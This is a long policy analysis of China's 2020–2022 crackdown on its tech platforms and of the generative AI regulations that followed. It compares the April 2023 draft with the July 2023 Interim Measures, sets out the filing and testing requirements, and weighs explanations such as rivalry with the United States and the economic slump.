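Noahpinion's *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* puts this view most fully. The government attacked consumer internet companies while it backed Huawei, poured money into chips and kept spending heavily on AI. The post speculates that China's leaders wanted power relative to rival nations and thought consumer apps contributed too little to it. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had deferred to the leadership and still lost more money than Jack Ma, which makes it unlikely that Beijing was only punishing insubordination.

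The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s assault on tech will change China’s trajectory* was more cautious, saying that geopolitics "may be spurring them on", along with the wish to humble tycoons. Hofman (2021), in *China’s crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, agreed about the aim but warned that the crackdown could sap the entrepreneurial energy on which Chinese technology depended. According to the Lowy Institute, Xi judged private companies by whether they strengthened the state or threatened its power. A large platform could fail that test for purely domestic reasons.

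Some official texts do support the reading. Noahpinion drew on Wang's earlier letters, one of which quoted Xi as saying that China must never deindustrialise. The remark comes from *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, a speech Xi gave in April 2020, half a year before the crackdown. In it he called for supply chains that China could control itself, and for making foreign industries depend on China enough to deter their governments from cutting off supplies. He plainly expected economic conflict. But nothing there implies that the consumer internet had to shrink. Just before the passage on manufacturing, Xi praised China's online economy as "world-leading" and told officials to build on its momentum.

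The party newspaper People's Daily came closest to stating the idea. Internet companies were spending billions on community group buying, in which neighbours order cheap groceries together through an app. On 11 December 2020, the day the Politburo called for stronger antitrust enforcement, the paper urged these companies to stop thinking about "a few bundles of cabbage" and to develop technologies that the United States was restricting, as The China Project's *Consumers love cheap groceries, but can community group buying withstand government scrutiny?* recounts. China Daily reported that shares in companies offering group buying fell sharply the following Monday.

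The regulators' later actions had little to do with chips, however. According to Xinmin Weekly (2022), SAMR and the commerce ministry gave the companies nine prohibitions later that month, aimed mainly at abuse of market power and at using customers' data to overcharge them. In March 2021 SAMR fined five group-buying businesses for improper pricing, four of them 1.5 million yuan each and the fifth 500,000. Fines this small would not make a large company reassign its engineers, and Alibaba, JD and Pinduoduo returned to group buying during Shanghai's lockdown in 2022. People's Daily was not consistent either. Three days after the cabbage commentary, it listed organising neighbours' grocery orders among the new occupations that were creating jobs.

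The stock exchange rules are better evidence, because they directed capital. On 16 April 2021, six days after Alibaba's fine, the Shanghai Stock Exchange amended its rules for the STAR Market, a board for science and technology companies where Ant had planned to list. Xinhua's *SSE amends STAR market IPO application rules to support hard tech-centered firms* (2021) reports that the exchange would support hard technology companies, restrict financial technology companies and those whose innovation lay in their business model, and bar property developers and investment firms. New listings on the board had raised $20 billion in 2020, according to Asia Financial, so access to it mattered. But the exchange had issued the first version of these rules in March 2020, before the crackdown, and a government can favour chipmakers in this way without fining anyone.

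### What investors did

Venture capital investment in China rose from $86.7 billion in 2020 to a record $130.6 billion in 2021, according to figures from the research firm Preqin reported by TechNode (2022). The Japan Times (2022) reported that investors had turned from internet companies to chips, robotics and business software, and that biotechnology received $14.1 billion, ten times as much as in 2016. So the relative fall that Rong and colleagues measured in platform industries did not mean that investors as a group were abandoning China, at least in 2021.

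The shift had started before the crackdown, however. Hardware start-ups in Greater China raised $1.4 billion in 2016 and $5.1 billion in 2020, then $5.4 billion in the first half of 2021, according to PitchBook data in Fortune (2021). Funding had more than tripled before the crackdown could have had much effect. State support for chipmaking and the American restrictions are likelier causes of that first rise, though the crackdown probably sped up the shift afterwards. Industry executives told PE Insights that private equity funds were moving into chips and renewable energy, which they hoped would be less exposed to sudden policy changes. This explains why investors moved, but the government may have caused the move without planning it.

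The boom did not last. MacroPolo (2024) found that China's 40 leading venture funds made fewer deals and invested less after 2021, although a growing share of their money went to hard technology. MacroPolo's hard technology category includes logistics and construction, and a larger share of a shrinking total may not be more money. In 2026 venture activity was still below its 2021 peak, though AI's share was growing, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026).

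### A motive or a later justification?

This result does not show that it was the plan. The title of Gulf Today's *China hasn’t destroyed the tech sector, It’s sharpened it* (2024) suggests that it was, but the article notes that the number of start-ups peaked in 2018, two years before the crackdown, and was 50,000 lower by 2023. Noahpinion's updates through the summer of 2021 counted the action against tutoring, games and then property as further support for its theory, since none of these industries adds much to national power. Such support is weak if nearly every new target confirms the theory. The last update cited an essay, widely republished by state media, that called for a "profound transformation" to make China strong enough to fight the United States. The essay appeared long after the Ant decision, and its writer was a Maoist commentator, not an official responsible for the policy.

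Wang, whose earlier letters had inspired the theory, did not accept its strong form. The *2021 letter* says that reordering technological priorities was probably not Beijing's main goal. Wang thought the leaders mostly believed that weaker platforms would help smaller companies, and wanted political control over big ones. But Wang also saw an ideological element, a refusal to regard the consumer internet as the height of technology. The letter explains how restricting app companies might help chipmakers, even though apps use chips. If investors mostly fund social networks, those companies can outbid chipmakers for the best engineers, as Facebook and Google arguably outbid Intel. Beijing wanted investors and students to choose fields other than the consumer internet.

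The individual cases fit Wang's order of importance. The cases against Ant and Alibaba concerned lending risks and the treatment of merchants, and the education ministry said it had surveyed 700,000 parents before the ban on profits from tutoring. These actions can be explained without the preference for hard technology. That preference is more useful for explaining why the government gave chipmakers tax breaks in the same months and why the leaders tolerated such large losses among the platforms. It is on record from early 2020, so nobody invented it afterwards to excuse the damage. It was probably a secondary motive that commentators later treated as the main one.

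Rivalry with the United States was present throughout the platform crackdown, but China's leaders did not see it as a reason to spare consumer platforms, because they did not expect shopping, deliveries or games to decide the contest. The rivalry gave them another reason to be strict when American authorities might gain access to a platform's data. The state was already funding AI development, yet the CAC wrote its first rules for algorithms in those years. Because the rivalry already existed, its arrival can't explain the gentler treatment of AI developers after 2022. A change in how far behind the leaders thought China was, or in which companies they thought it needed, could still explain it.

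## What do China's AI rules require, and how were they softened?

China's first two binding AI regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, date from the crackdown years. They created the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must record certain algorithms. When the CAC regulated chatbots in 2023, it reused the registry from that harsher period.

### The first two regulations

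The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) sorts their requirements into content duties, user rights and business practices. Platforms must "actively transmit positive energy", and their staff must be able to intervene in lists of top searches so that promoted items fit official values. Users can switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags a platform uses to profile them. They can also demand an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their rights.

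Companies may not use algorithms for monopolistic practices or unreasonable price discrimination. They must also protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The protection for workers originated outside the party, with a 2020 magazine article on how delivery apps' algorithms exploited and endangered riders. The article caused such an outcry that regulators added the clause within a year.

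Platforms added switches for turning off recommendations, but Singer and Sheehan consider many of the provisions, including the one on positive energy, too vague to enforce.

The deep synthesis rules took effect in January 2023 and cover AI that generates or alters text, images, audio or video. Providers must not produce fake news, and must check what users ask for and what the system generates. When users edit someone's face or voice, providers must remind them to get that person's consent. Providers must also label synthetic content, a duty regulators have since expanded.

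Developers must list an algorithm in the registry if it can influence public opinion or has "social mobilization capabilities", the official phrase for a service people could use to organise. They must report how they trained the algorithm, which datasets they used and how they use the algorithm, and complete a security self-assessment. The public can see only a limited version of the filing.

Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app, because filings are made per algorithm, not per product. At the first meetings about these filings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff explained it with metaphors. The officials learned from these meetings which information was useful and what they could realistically ask of developers.

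### From the April draft to the July regulation

The deep synthesis rules technically covered most chatbots, but the CAC thought them inadequate. They targeted deepfakes, and labels are less useful on text than on fake videos. They also applied only to services provided over the internet. So on 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI. The final Interim Measures followed on 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

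The table compares the draft and final texts. For the draft, it uses the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). For the final text, it uses the English version in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

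| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No exemption stated | Exempt if the developer offers no service to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy of outputs | Outputs must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
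| Security assessment and registration | Every service offered to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden outputs | Filter them, and retrain the model within three months so that they do not recur | Stop and remove them promptly, correct the model, and report to the authorities |
| User identification | Users must give their real identity | Clause removed |
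| Overreliance and addiction | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of business ethics | Warn, restrict or suspend users, for illegal activity only |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The changes on accuracy mattered most, because no developer could have met the draft's standard. Language models learn from more text than anyone can check for truth, much of it scraped from websites, and they sometimes invent facts. Angela Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the change as a move from strict compliance towards a negligence standard. Under the final text, a provider is at fault if it failed to take suitable measures against false answers, whereas the draft treated a false answer as a violation in itself.

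Dropping the three-month deadline for retraining also gave developers more time to correct their models and removed a potentially huge cost, since training a large model is expensive. But the final text added a requirement that providers report illegal content and users' illegal activities to the authorities, which made developers more useful to the police and the CAC as informants.

The exemption for research may be a smaller concession than it looks. In the common English translation, the draft applies to the research, development and use of generative AI, and also to services for the public. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, consider this translation misleading and read the Chinese text as covering research and development only where a company also serves the public. If they are right, the CAC never proposed to regulate research and development alone.

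The draft did not define "the public", and Sun and Zeng asked whether a model licensed to one company for in-house use would count. The final text largely settles the question by exempting such use. Zhang considers this exemption extremely important because it leaves a wide range of business and industrial uses outside the regulation.

Two of the other deletions, the identity clause and the fine, changed less than the table suggests. The identity clause referred to an existing duty under the Cybersecurity Law, and the deep synthesis rules already required users to register with their real names. Both requirements remained in force after the clause was deleted. The deleted fine had a maximum worth less than $15,000. For penalties, both the draft and the final rules refer first to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which the CAC had used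 to fine Didi more than 8 billion yuan. A developer that mishandled personal data on that scale could still face a very large penalty.

The final Interim Measures contain much more about growth than the draft, which had only one article supporting innovation. They promise "equal emphasis on development and security" and tolerant, cautious supervision. They encourage Chinese work on algorithms and chips, as well as shared computing resources and public platforms for training data. Their listed legal foundations include the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which exists to promote research and industry. These provisions give companies no rights they could enforce in court, but they show officials how the leadership wants them to use their discretion.

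Regulators did not relax the rules on political content in the same way. Both versions require outputs to reflect socialist values and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. The final text dropped a vague ban on anything that might upset the "economic order or social order", but added bans on content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image.

It also authorised the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. By February 2023, regulators had already told Tencent and Ant not to offer access to ChatGPT, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. OpenAI was also reportedly blocking users in mainland China. Chinese developers therefore had little American competition for the customers the regulation covered.

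### Who asked for the changes

The narrower duty to undergo a security assessment has the clearest origin of the changes. Seven Chinese scholars proposed that the CAC limit the assessment to services that could actually sway opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does so. The CAC also weakened the duty to guarantee the truth of training data. Industry representatives and lawyers had questioned whether anyone could do this when developers use text from the open internet and data generated by other AI systems.

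Scholars also held roundtables and published suggested amendments, many of which appear in the final text, according to Singer and Sheehan. Baidu, the search company, lobbied quietly for similar changes. It had an obvious interest in them, having released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users only a month before the draft appeared.

The NDRC's part is harder to establish. Singer and Sheehan infer its influence from its being the second signatory. Zhang infers it from the pro-growth duties of the ministries that joined the CAC, which also included the science ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which promotes the AI industry. Zhang concludes that the text was a compromise after intense bargaining, in which the officials who favoured development prevailed. That is plausible, since the CAC wrote the strict draft alone and seven agencies signed the softer version.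 But neither account identifies a clause that the NDRC is known to have changed, and the CAC may have accepted the scholars' objections on their merits. Even if the agencies did bargain, that would not show whether rivalry with the United States decided the outcome.

### What a company must do before releasing a chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a chatbot. The Interim Measures do not apply while only the company's engineers use the model. Before opening the chatbot to the public in China, the company needs to decide whether the service could influence public opinion. A general chatbot that discusses news and history plainly could, so the company must complete a security assessment and file with the CAC.

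The company gathers the same kind of information that earlier developers gave the registry, including how it trained the model and on which data. Then it tests the model. The detailed criteria come from the standards committee TC260, whose requirements of February 2024 translated the regulation's broad duties into percentages:

- The company checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 98 percent must pass.
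- It puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- From a set of questions that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95 percent.
- From a set of ordinary questions that it ought to answer, it may refuse no more than 5 percent.

These pass marks are much looser than the draft's demand that all outputs be true and accurate. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. But a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot reject every question that mentions politics, because refusals are limited too. Singer and Sheehan still call the standard "highly burdensome". They report that specialised CAC teams audited models and looked closely at how often they responded appropriately to politically sensitive questions, so a company's own test results are not final.

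The start-up submits its filing through the local branch of the CAC. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said that individual guidance for companies had reduced the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had 216 filed models, more than any other city, so its officials were also the most experienced. Baidu had waited longer, as invited users could try Ernie Bot from March 2023, but the CAC did not approve a public release until 31 August, when it also approved the services of ten other companies. Baidu spent part of those five months waiting for the regulation, which came into force only two weeks before the approval.

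After approval, the start-up must show users the model's name and filing number. It must also label generated content, handle complaints and report illegal material.

The process is lighter for a company whose chatbot simply calls someone else's approved model through a programming interface. It registers with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) instead of completing a national filing. Between September and October 2026, 224 applications were registered locally and 133 services completed the national filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 133 included three services that run on mobile phones and one companion service, a category whose own rules took effect in July.

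The number of approved services has grown quickly. Companies completed 64 national filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The total was then 302, and the services had more than 600 million registered uses, according to Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025). Companies completed another 446 filings in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with a further 955 applications registered locally.

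Those figures show that the approval system did not stop companies from releasing chatbots in large numbers. The CAC's notices list only successes, so they do not show how many companies failed, gave up or never applied. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models but that only about 40 had approval. By the end of 2025 they had released more than 1,500 large models, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), compared with 748 filed services. The gap shows how much development takes place outside the approval system. It is not a failure rate, since many models are for research or business customers and need no filing.

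### Are the rules mainly a signal?

Zhang argues that these laws matter more for what they communicate than for what they forbid. The theory comes from the American legal scholar Richard McAdams, who wrote about the "expressive" power of law. A law can change behaviour even if no one is punished, because people learn from it what those in power want and can use it as a common point to coordinate around.

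Zhang thinks this works especially well in China, where agencies and courts take their cue from the leadership. When regulators publish a strict draft and then visibly relax it, investors and officials learn which way policy is moving. A regulation is also a more credible signal than a speech, because rival ministries had to agree on it.

On this view, the Interim Measures protect the public very little. They mostly repeat existing duties on privacy, competition and intellectual property. For example, they require developers not to infringe copyright but leave unclear whether training a model on a copyrighted book is an infringement. As of early 2024, when Zhang's evidence ends, Chinese authorities had not used the AI regulations to hold a developer liable for such harms.

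The security assessments concentrate on information control. Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang likewise describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at content safety and security. Angela Zhang also cites a 2023 finding by Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. A chatbot could therefore pass every political question without being tested on whether it would help with a cyberattack.

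In 2022 Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted laws to promote their AI industries. Both require companies to assess high-risk AI before using it, but neither explains how to tell which systems are high-risk, so the requirement has little practical force. In May 2023 Beijing's city government introduced a policy to help developers find training data, and by early 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised vouchers to help start-ups pay for computing power.

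These laws show that cities wanted the AI industry to grow, but they are weak evidence that the Interim Measures sent a signal. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed theirs about a year before the Measures existed, before ChatGPT was released and while the CAC was still drafting the deep synthesis rules. Cities were trying to attract AI companies even during the crackdown. They have kept doing so, which better supports Zhang's wider claim. In July 2026, Hangzhou and Xiamen were drafting regulations to promote AI, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter *人工智能月刊* (2026).

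Zhang's main evidence from the courts is a November 2023 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court. A man had made a picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and sued someone who used the picture without permission. The court ruled that copyright protected the picture because he had put enough of his own thought into choosing the prompts and settings. It treated the generator as a tool, like a camera. The US Copyright Office had generally refused to protect such images. The presiding judge, Zhu Ge, later said in an interview that recognising copyright would encourage people to use AI creatively and so help the technology develop.

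The interview suggests that a judge had industrial policy in mind. But the ruling gave a user a right and did not relieve developers of any duty. Zhang also warns that the ruling could eventually harm developers. If AI-generated pictures and text flood the market and discourage human creators, developers will have less high-quality material to train their models on.

### The burden before release

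The same regulations look heavy to a company that wants to launch a product. In 2023, a Chinese developer had to pass tests and complete a filing before releasing a chatbot, while an American developer didn't need any agency's permission. The most demanding federal measure of that period, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required developers of powerful models to disclose their safety test results, but it left unclear what would happen if a test revealed a danger. Zhang acknowledges the burden on Chinese developers, and calls China the first and only country to require something like a licence before launch. Some Chinese lawyers told Zhang that the requirement eased from late 2023, when many companies only had to register with a local office. The CAC's current notices limit that lighter route to products built on models that already have approval.

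Zhang still thinks that Chinese developers had the easier position overall. American companies faced lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination, which led some to begin paying publishers for content. In Europe, the AI Act, then about to become law, would allow fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Chinese developers had little to fear from courts or large AI-specific fines.

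But a filing can delay a model's release, whereas a lawsuit comes afterward. New models appear every few months, so a small company can lose its lead during a two-month wait, while a large one such as Baidu or OpenAI can pay for lawyers and withstand the delay. Neither Zhang nor Singer and Sheehan estimate the cost of compliance, so the claim that Chinese rules gave developers a net advantage remains unproven.

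Separating political content from other harms resolves much of the disagreement. Zhang summarizes China's approach as strict information control combined with industry-friendly regulation. The heavy tests before release are mostly part of information control, while the lenient treatment that Zhang documents on copyright, business uses and dangerous capabilities is part of the industry-friendly regulation. When the CAC softened its draft in 2023, it dropped demands that would have stopped developers from operating but kept the power to decide which chatbots the Chinese public may use.

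### The missing AI law

In June 2023, between the draft and the final Interim Measures, the State Council announced it would begin preparing an Artificial Intelligence Law to submit to the legislature. Chinese scholars expected the law to combine the separate regulations into one comprehensive law, somewhat like the European AI Act. That August, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published a model law to show what the official one might contain.

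The government then postponed the comprehensive law. Singer and Sheehan connect the delay with the wider turn towards development, and say China chose to amend its existing rules step by step. The delay suited developers, because a comprehensive law could have extended binding duties to the research and business uses that the Interim Measures exempt. It may also have discouraged strict local rules, which Zhang suggests local governments avoided because a future national law might contradict them.

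Three years after the State Council's announcement, China still had no comprehensive AI law, but the government had not abandoned the plan. In July 2026 the NDRC, the ministry responsible for economic growth, spoke of speeding up work on the law, according to Merits & Tree. A Politburo meeting that month called for a better system of AI governance.

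## Does the race explain the gentler treatment of AI developers?

Rivalry with the United States probably helped China's AI developers, but it can't be the whole reason for their gentler treatment. The government signalled an easing of the platform crackdown in March 2022, more than six months before the American chip controls and eight months before ChatGPT. By July 2023, when the CAC softened its chatbot rules, the premier was courting companies that SAMR had fined in 2021. A good explanation also has to account for the easing toward shopping and delivery platforms.

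### Five explanations

The race explanation starts with two shocks in the autumn of 2022. In October, the United States restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. At the time, the controls looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI development. Singer and Sheehan judge that their eventual effect was only modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chipmaker Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. Then, in November, ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind American ones despite years of heavy investment. If the race was the cause, leaders should have relaxed the rules for AI developers, but not necessarily for companies such as food delivery platforms.

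The economy was also in serious trouble. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Property investment fell by 10 percent, and many local governments could not pay salaries. The government needed private companies to hire and invest, so it had a reason to ease the pressure on all of them, whether or not they built AI. Angela Zhang cites both causes, arguing that the chip controls sharpened the rivalry and gave the government less reason to regulate AI strictly, while the slump made strict regulation harder to sustain.

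Zhang's own theory, that regulation moves from lax to harsh and then eases, does not depend on a foreign rival or a recession. Consumer internet companies had their lax phase in the 2010s. In 2015 the government adopted Internet Plus, a plan to upgrade older industries with online technology, which Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, had first proposed. Agencies hesitated to act against companies with such government backing. In 2024 Zhang told The Wire China that AI was at the very beginning of its own cycle, and that regulators would tend to do too little and were very unlikely to act aggressively against any large AI company. A massive abuse of AI that threatened social stability could bring on the harsh phase, according to a summary of Zhang's views in The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*.

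Officials may also have learned from the damage done by the crackdown. Zhang says regulators have a "painful memory" of it. In December 2023, video game regulators published draft rules and expected little reaction, since earlier drafts had circulated among lawyers. Share prices fell so sharply that, in Zhang's view, every agency now had to be extremely cautious. If this explanation is right, regulators should be cautious in all industries, and their caution should fade as the memory does.

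Finally, a chatbot may worry the party less than a social media platform does. Singer and Sheehan point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time. If it says something forbidden about Taiwan or Tiananmen, one user reads it, whereas a post on social media can go viral. That would justify lighter rules for chatbots even without a rival or a recession.

The table compares these explanations with what happened.

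| | Platforms after 2022 | AI rules, 2023–2024 | Policy after DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Easing from spring 2022, large new fine in 2026 | Strict draft, softer final text three months later | Public backing for developers, some new rules, no crackdown |
| **The race** | Poor fit: gives no reason for the easing | Good fit | Unclear: China had narrowed the gap but was still competing |
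| **The slump** | Good fit until 2026 | Good fit | Good fit for AI developers, poor fit for platforms |
| **Zhang's cycle** | Good fit, but the theory gives no dates | Fits the final text better than the draft | Good fit |
| **Lessons of the crackdown** | Good fit until 2026 | Fits the final text, not the draft | Partial fit |
| **One-to-one product** | No prediction | Explains mild rules, but not the change between April and July | Partial fit: labelling rules cover content that can spread |

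The strict draft of April 2023 is hard to explain under nearly all of these accounts. The CAC published it six months after the chip controls and more than four months after ChatGPT, when the economy was weak and the damage from the crackdown was well known. Chatbots also already talked to users one at a time, as they did in July when the final rules came out. None of these pressures had been enough to make the CAC write a mild draft. They probably affected the final text through the scholars, companies and ministries that became involved after the draft came out.

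### Singer and Sheehan's model

Singer and Sheehan combine the race and the economy in one model. One driver is technological confidence, which makes leaders readier to put control ahead of growth. The other is the state of the economy, because a healthy economy can absorb the damage from strict regulation. The model divides the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | How leaders saw China's AI | Economic growth | Policy |
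|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | About 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, minimal regulation |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in important areas | 2.3 percent in 2020, 8.4 percent in 2021 | Action against platforms, first AI regulations |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | 3.1 percent in 2022, 5.4 percent in 2023 | Softer chatbot rules, larger role for the NDRC |
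| Crossroads, from early 2025 | Near the frontier again, after R1 | Weak | Open |

In the Go-Go Era, the government was keen to fund AI and had little interest in regulating it. China's share of global equity investment in AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when the American share was 38 percent. Singer and Sheehan attribute the light regulation to a belief that China had to develop AI quickly to remain competitive. This applies the race explanation to an earlier period, and it fits the 2017 development plan well.

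They also say that the two drivers moved together until 2025, and that this made policy fairly easy to predict. Their growth figures don't support this very well. The economy grew faster in the Go-Go Era than in 2022 or 2023, yet the government regulated AI least during that era. And the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was lower than in the slump year of 2022.

The explanation then depends mostly on leaders' technological confidence, which is hard to observe. If the main evidence for that confidence is companies' success, anyone who already knows that policy turned harsh in 2021 can find successes from that year to explain it. Had policy been mild, they could have cited Xi's worries about chips instead. A proper test of the model would need a record of what leaders thought about China's position that did not depend on how they then treated companies.

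The model does make a prediction, though. R1 restored the leaders' confidence while the economy stayed weak, so the two drivers now pointed in opposite directions. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. In July 2025, Singer and Sheehan saw early signs that China's renewed strength was leading the government to tighten control again, and they expected further tightening if the economy improved.

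Sheehan has since described the period differently, in a 2026 podcast, AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*. He treats the years from 2023 to the present as a single era in which policy moved back towards development, with many smaller swings along the way. Podcast answers simplify, but if R1 had set off a return to control on the scale of 2021, Sheehan is unlikely to have left it out.

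### The easing of the platforms

The platforms are the best test of the race explanation, because shopping and food delivery had little to do with ChatGPT. In December 2022 the annual Central Economic Work Conference promised to support platforms in development, job creation and international competition. Pekingnology's *Full text & analysis* notes that the official summary no longer mentioned antitrust, a priority two years earlier. In the South China Morning Post, Ben Jiang called the conference the strongest signal yet that two years of intense scrutiny were almost over.

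The platforms and the AI developers got relief in the same week of July 2023. On 7 July the central bank closed the Ant case with a fine. The Interim Measures are dated 10 July. On 12 July Premier Li Qiang met executives from Alibaba, Meituan, ByteDance's Douyin and other platforms and called the companies "trailblazers of the era", according to Stars and Stripes (2023), which linked the change to the weakening economy. NDTV reported that Li promised to make platform regulation more transparent and predictable. The Asia Business Daily's *Is China Ending Its Crackdown on Big Tech?* adds that the government wanted to lower compliance costs, and that investors thought the Ant fine had removed much of the uncertainty.

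The platforms were arguably in the race too. Premier Li told them to improve their international competitiveness (Fan and Mo, 2023, *Key growth role seen for platform firms*). That week, the NDRC praised Tencent and Meituan for helping the country's semiconductor efforts (Stephanie Li, 2023, *China Premier met major platform companies, vows more support*). Alibaba sent its cloud unit to the meeting with him, and AI developers train their models on cloud computing. So the leaders may have been kinder to the platforms partly because these companies had money and engineers for the technologies that mattered.

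This objection has some force, but less than it seems. Xi had used nearly the same language about international competitiveness in March 2021, and SAMR still fined Alibaba a few weeks later. The guests in July 2023 also included the social media app Xiaohongshu and the freight service Huolala, while the discount marketplace PDD sent a written speech. None of these companies seems important to China's position in AI in 2023. The easing had also begun in spring 2022, after share prices fell and before the worst shocks of the race. The slump and the crackdown's cost explain the platforms' relief better than the race does.

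The race may still have affected the AI rules. Two companies can get the same relief for different reasons, and the slump may have been only one of several pressures on the CAC. But the softer rules of 2023 are not strong evidence that the race mattered, because the weak economy would have given leaders a reason to soften them anyway.

### After R1

The race explanation's prediction for 2025 depends on why a race would make leaders lenient. If they were lenient because China was behind, they should have become stricter after R1, as Singer and Sheehan's model implies. If they were lenient because the contest was close and important, they had no reason to change after R1. The mild policy of 2025 counts against the first version. It fits the second, but a mild policy in almost any year would fit it too. The remaining defence of the first version is that leaders may not have felt as secure as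 R1 suggested. Chinese developers were still short of high-end chips, and Singer and Sheehan mention that this may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

About a month after R1 came out, on 17 February 2025, Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing. It was the first such meeting since November 2018, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Xi's Messages From Private Enterprise Symposium* (2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sat in the front row, as did Jack Ma, who had rarely appeared in public since regulators halted Ant's listing. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, interprets Liang's presence as a sign that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy and wanted to strengthen China's competitiveness in it, and Ma's as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation of private companies to support.

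The rest of the guest list suggests that the meeting had a broader purpose than supporting AI. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* also places the founder of the battery maker CATL and the chairman of the dairy company Feihe in the front row. The official report, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), is about the private sector as a whole. Xi was trying to restore confidence among private businesses generally, and AI developers were prominent among them because R1 had just made one of them famous.

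The following year, the government added rules for AI, including labeling requirements for generated content and the companion rules, and restricted the travel of some DeepSeek staff. More surprisingly, SAMR acted against platforms again.

### Platforms under pressure again

On 25 July 2026 SAMR penalised Trip.com, China's largest online travel company, for abusing its dominance in hotel bookings. It fined the company 3.52 billion yuan and confiscated 1.66 billion yuan in illegal gains. The fine was 7.5 percent of Trip.com's turnover in China, compared with 4 percent for Alibaba and 3 percent for Meituan in 2021. Slaughter and May's *A costly trip* calls the penalty SAMR's first significant action against a technology company since those two cases.

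Trip.com's offence was partly the same as Alibaba's. It required certain hotels to stay off competing platforms and made those that refused less visible online. It also demanded that other hotels give it lower prices than they gave its competitors. But the case differed from the 2021 campaign. SAMR spent about six months on it, examined more than 10,000 gigabytes of data and consulted technical experts. In Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026), the government presents the case as part of "regular antitrust oversight", roughly what it had promised when it ended the crackdown.

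SAMR also acted more widely. In April 2026 rules took effect that forbid platforms, including those that are not dominant, from forcing merchants to offer them the lowest price on the internet. In June SAMR drafted ten rules against excessive food delivery subsidies, saying the subsidies were hurting riders, consumers and the real economy (Yin, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, 2026). In September it began investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba and two other companies over hotel and travel bookings (The Straits Times, *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations*, 2026). CMS's *China regulatory update* describes 2026 as a year of tighter scrutiny for platforms in areas from antitrust to food safety.

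These actions are a problem for the slump explanation, because the economy was slowing at the time. Officials objected to "involution", a Chinese term for competition so fierce that nobody gains. SAMR thought the platforms' price wars squeezed hotels and restaurants and discouraged innovation. A weak economy had been a reason to leave platforms alone in 2023, but by 2026 it had become a reason to intervene. So whether weak growth leads to lighter regulation depends on whether officials think the companies are helping the economy or making things worse.

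The race does better at explaining why AI developers were treated more gently. By 2026 platforms and AI developers faced the same economy, leadership and rivalry, yet SAMR was imposing record penalty rates on platforms while the CAC's nationwide AI campaign mainly punished accounts, websites and small apps. Alibaba's travel unit was under investigation while the government regarded its AI division as a national asset. This is the pattern one would expect if leaders spare companies that matter for the contest with the United States, and it matches 2021, when the state funded AI while it punished shopping platforms.

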